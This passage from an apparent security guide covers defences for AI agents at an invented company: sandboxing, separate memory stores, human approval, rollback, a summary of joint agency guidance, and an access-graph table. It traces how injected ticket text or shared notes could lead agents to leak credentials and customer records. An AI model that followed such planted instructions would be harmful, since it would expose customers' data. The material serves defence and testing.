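A sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, should contain only the credentials the job needs and have no route to the metadata service, which might supply more. Giving each job its own kernel, as OpenAI now does for code that its models run, makes the sandbox harder to break out of. Destroying the sandbox after each job prevents an attacker from leaving anything in it for the next one.

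Outbound network limits stop the code from sending data out or fetching new instructions. They are hard to get right if the code needs anything from outside. A rule that allows access to GitHub also allows access to an attacker's GitHub account, so a company that allows an outside service has to restrict which of its accounts and addresses the code can use. The drawback is that engineers have to request access whenever a job needs something new.

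Separate stores stop a compromised support agent from reaching the engineering agent through shared notes. The support agent could write to one file and staff to another, and the engineering agent would read only the second. If the engineering agent needs facts from tickets, the support agent could fill in a form with a product number and a fault code from a fixed list, and the code around the model would reject anything else. An attacker could still cause a false report, but couldn't pass an instruction through the form. The engineering agent would lose the details that customers give in their own words, which engineers sometimes need.

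A tester can retest all of this without a model. The tester runs their own code in the sandbox, tries to reach the metadata service and to send data to a server they control, and looks for files left by an earlier job. They also try to save free text in the form.

### Approval, revocation and rollback

Some harmful actions are within an agent's proper permissions, so a permission check won't stop them. A person can review these actions before the agent takes them, and this kind of review provided much of the protection in tests of OpenAI's Operator agent.

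People who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. The company can also make more actions reversible. For example, if the database keeps deleted records for 30 days, deletions no longer need approval. Sending an email still does, because nobody can recall it. To retest the approval step, the company can mix a few requests that staff should reject into an ordinary day's approvals and count how many they let through.

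When prevention fails, the company should revoke the attacker's access before it restores any data, or he may plant the same text again. It should then restore the notes, memories and records from copies that the compromised agent could not change. Frequent copies reduce the loss of genuine entries. In a drill, the tester sets off a decoy credential's alarm, measures how long the agents' tokens keep working, and then checks the restored data for markers he planted.

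### Joint guidance from six government agencies

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance on agents. It wrote the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. By that standard, the invented company shouldn't have deployed either of its agents as it did, because one can read every customer's record and the other runs code in an environment that holds a cloud credential.

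One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the invented company. An agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account details. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises that component, while the agent continues to rely on permission decisions made when it started. The attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. To avoid relying on outdated decisions, the agencies recommend checking identity and permission again at every request.

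Much of their other advice matches the measures above:

- **Identity:** Give each agent its own keys, keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't on it.
- **Credentials:** Replace permanent secrets with ones that expire when the job ends, and don't let agents change their own privileges.
- **Isolation:** Put high-risk agents in separate domains, and prevent agents from writing to the logs.
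- **Approval:** Have designers or operators decide which actions need a person's approval, instead of leaving it to the agent. Examples include system resets, outbound network traffic and deleting critical records.
- **Recovery:** Keep earlier versions so that staff can return the system to a known good state.

The agencies accept that input filters only partly reduce the risk. They also recommend automatically cutting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This could contain an attack faster than staff could, but an attacker might trigger the cuts to disable the agent.

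The guidance gives no measurements of what these controls cost or how well they work, and it doesn't rank them. A company with limited time can use its own access graph to decide which to introduce first.

### Two changes at the invented company

The test plan was to check whether someone who can submit a ticket can obtain the cloud credential or another customer's record. Two changes would prevent both.

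The company first deletes the cloud credential from the engineering agent's host and blocks the metadata service. It then replaces the support agent's database account with a separate token for each ticket. The table describes a case in which the cloud credential gives access to the customer database and the host's network gives access to nothing else.

| Foothold | Reach today | After removing the credential | After both changes |
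|---|---|---|---|
| Public form | Everything | Both agents, the notes, the host and all customer records | Both agents, the notes, the host and the ticket author's own record |
| Support agent | Everything downstream of it, including all customer records and the cloud account | The notes, the engineering agent, the host and all customer records | The notes, the engineering agent, the host and records of customers whose tickets it handles |
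| Shared notes | The engineering agent, the host, the cloud account and all customer records | The engineering agent and the host | The engineering agent and the host |
| Host | The cloud account and all customer records | Nothing further | Nothing further |

Neither change alone protects customers' records. If the company only removes the credential, an attacker can still use a ticket to get the support agent to read the whole table. If it only limits the support agent, an attacker can use the notes to reach the host, then open the database with the cloud credential.

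The engineering agent may have needed the cloud account to read logs, but a separate service with read-only access could fetch them instead. The logs may contain text from strangers, which would add an arrow into the engineering agent, though strangers in this graph can already reach that agent through the notes.

To retest, the team repeats two runs from the test plan. It runs code on the host to look for a credential, and uses the first test customer's token to request the second customer's record. Neither run involves a model, so one attempt at each is enough until someone changes the configuration. The ticket and notes runs may still succeed, because the changes don't make either model harder to fool. A stranger could still run code on the host and waste its computing time or falsify its fault reports. If the company wants to prevent that too, it should next remove the arrow from the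 notes to the engineering agent.
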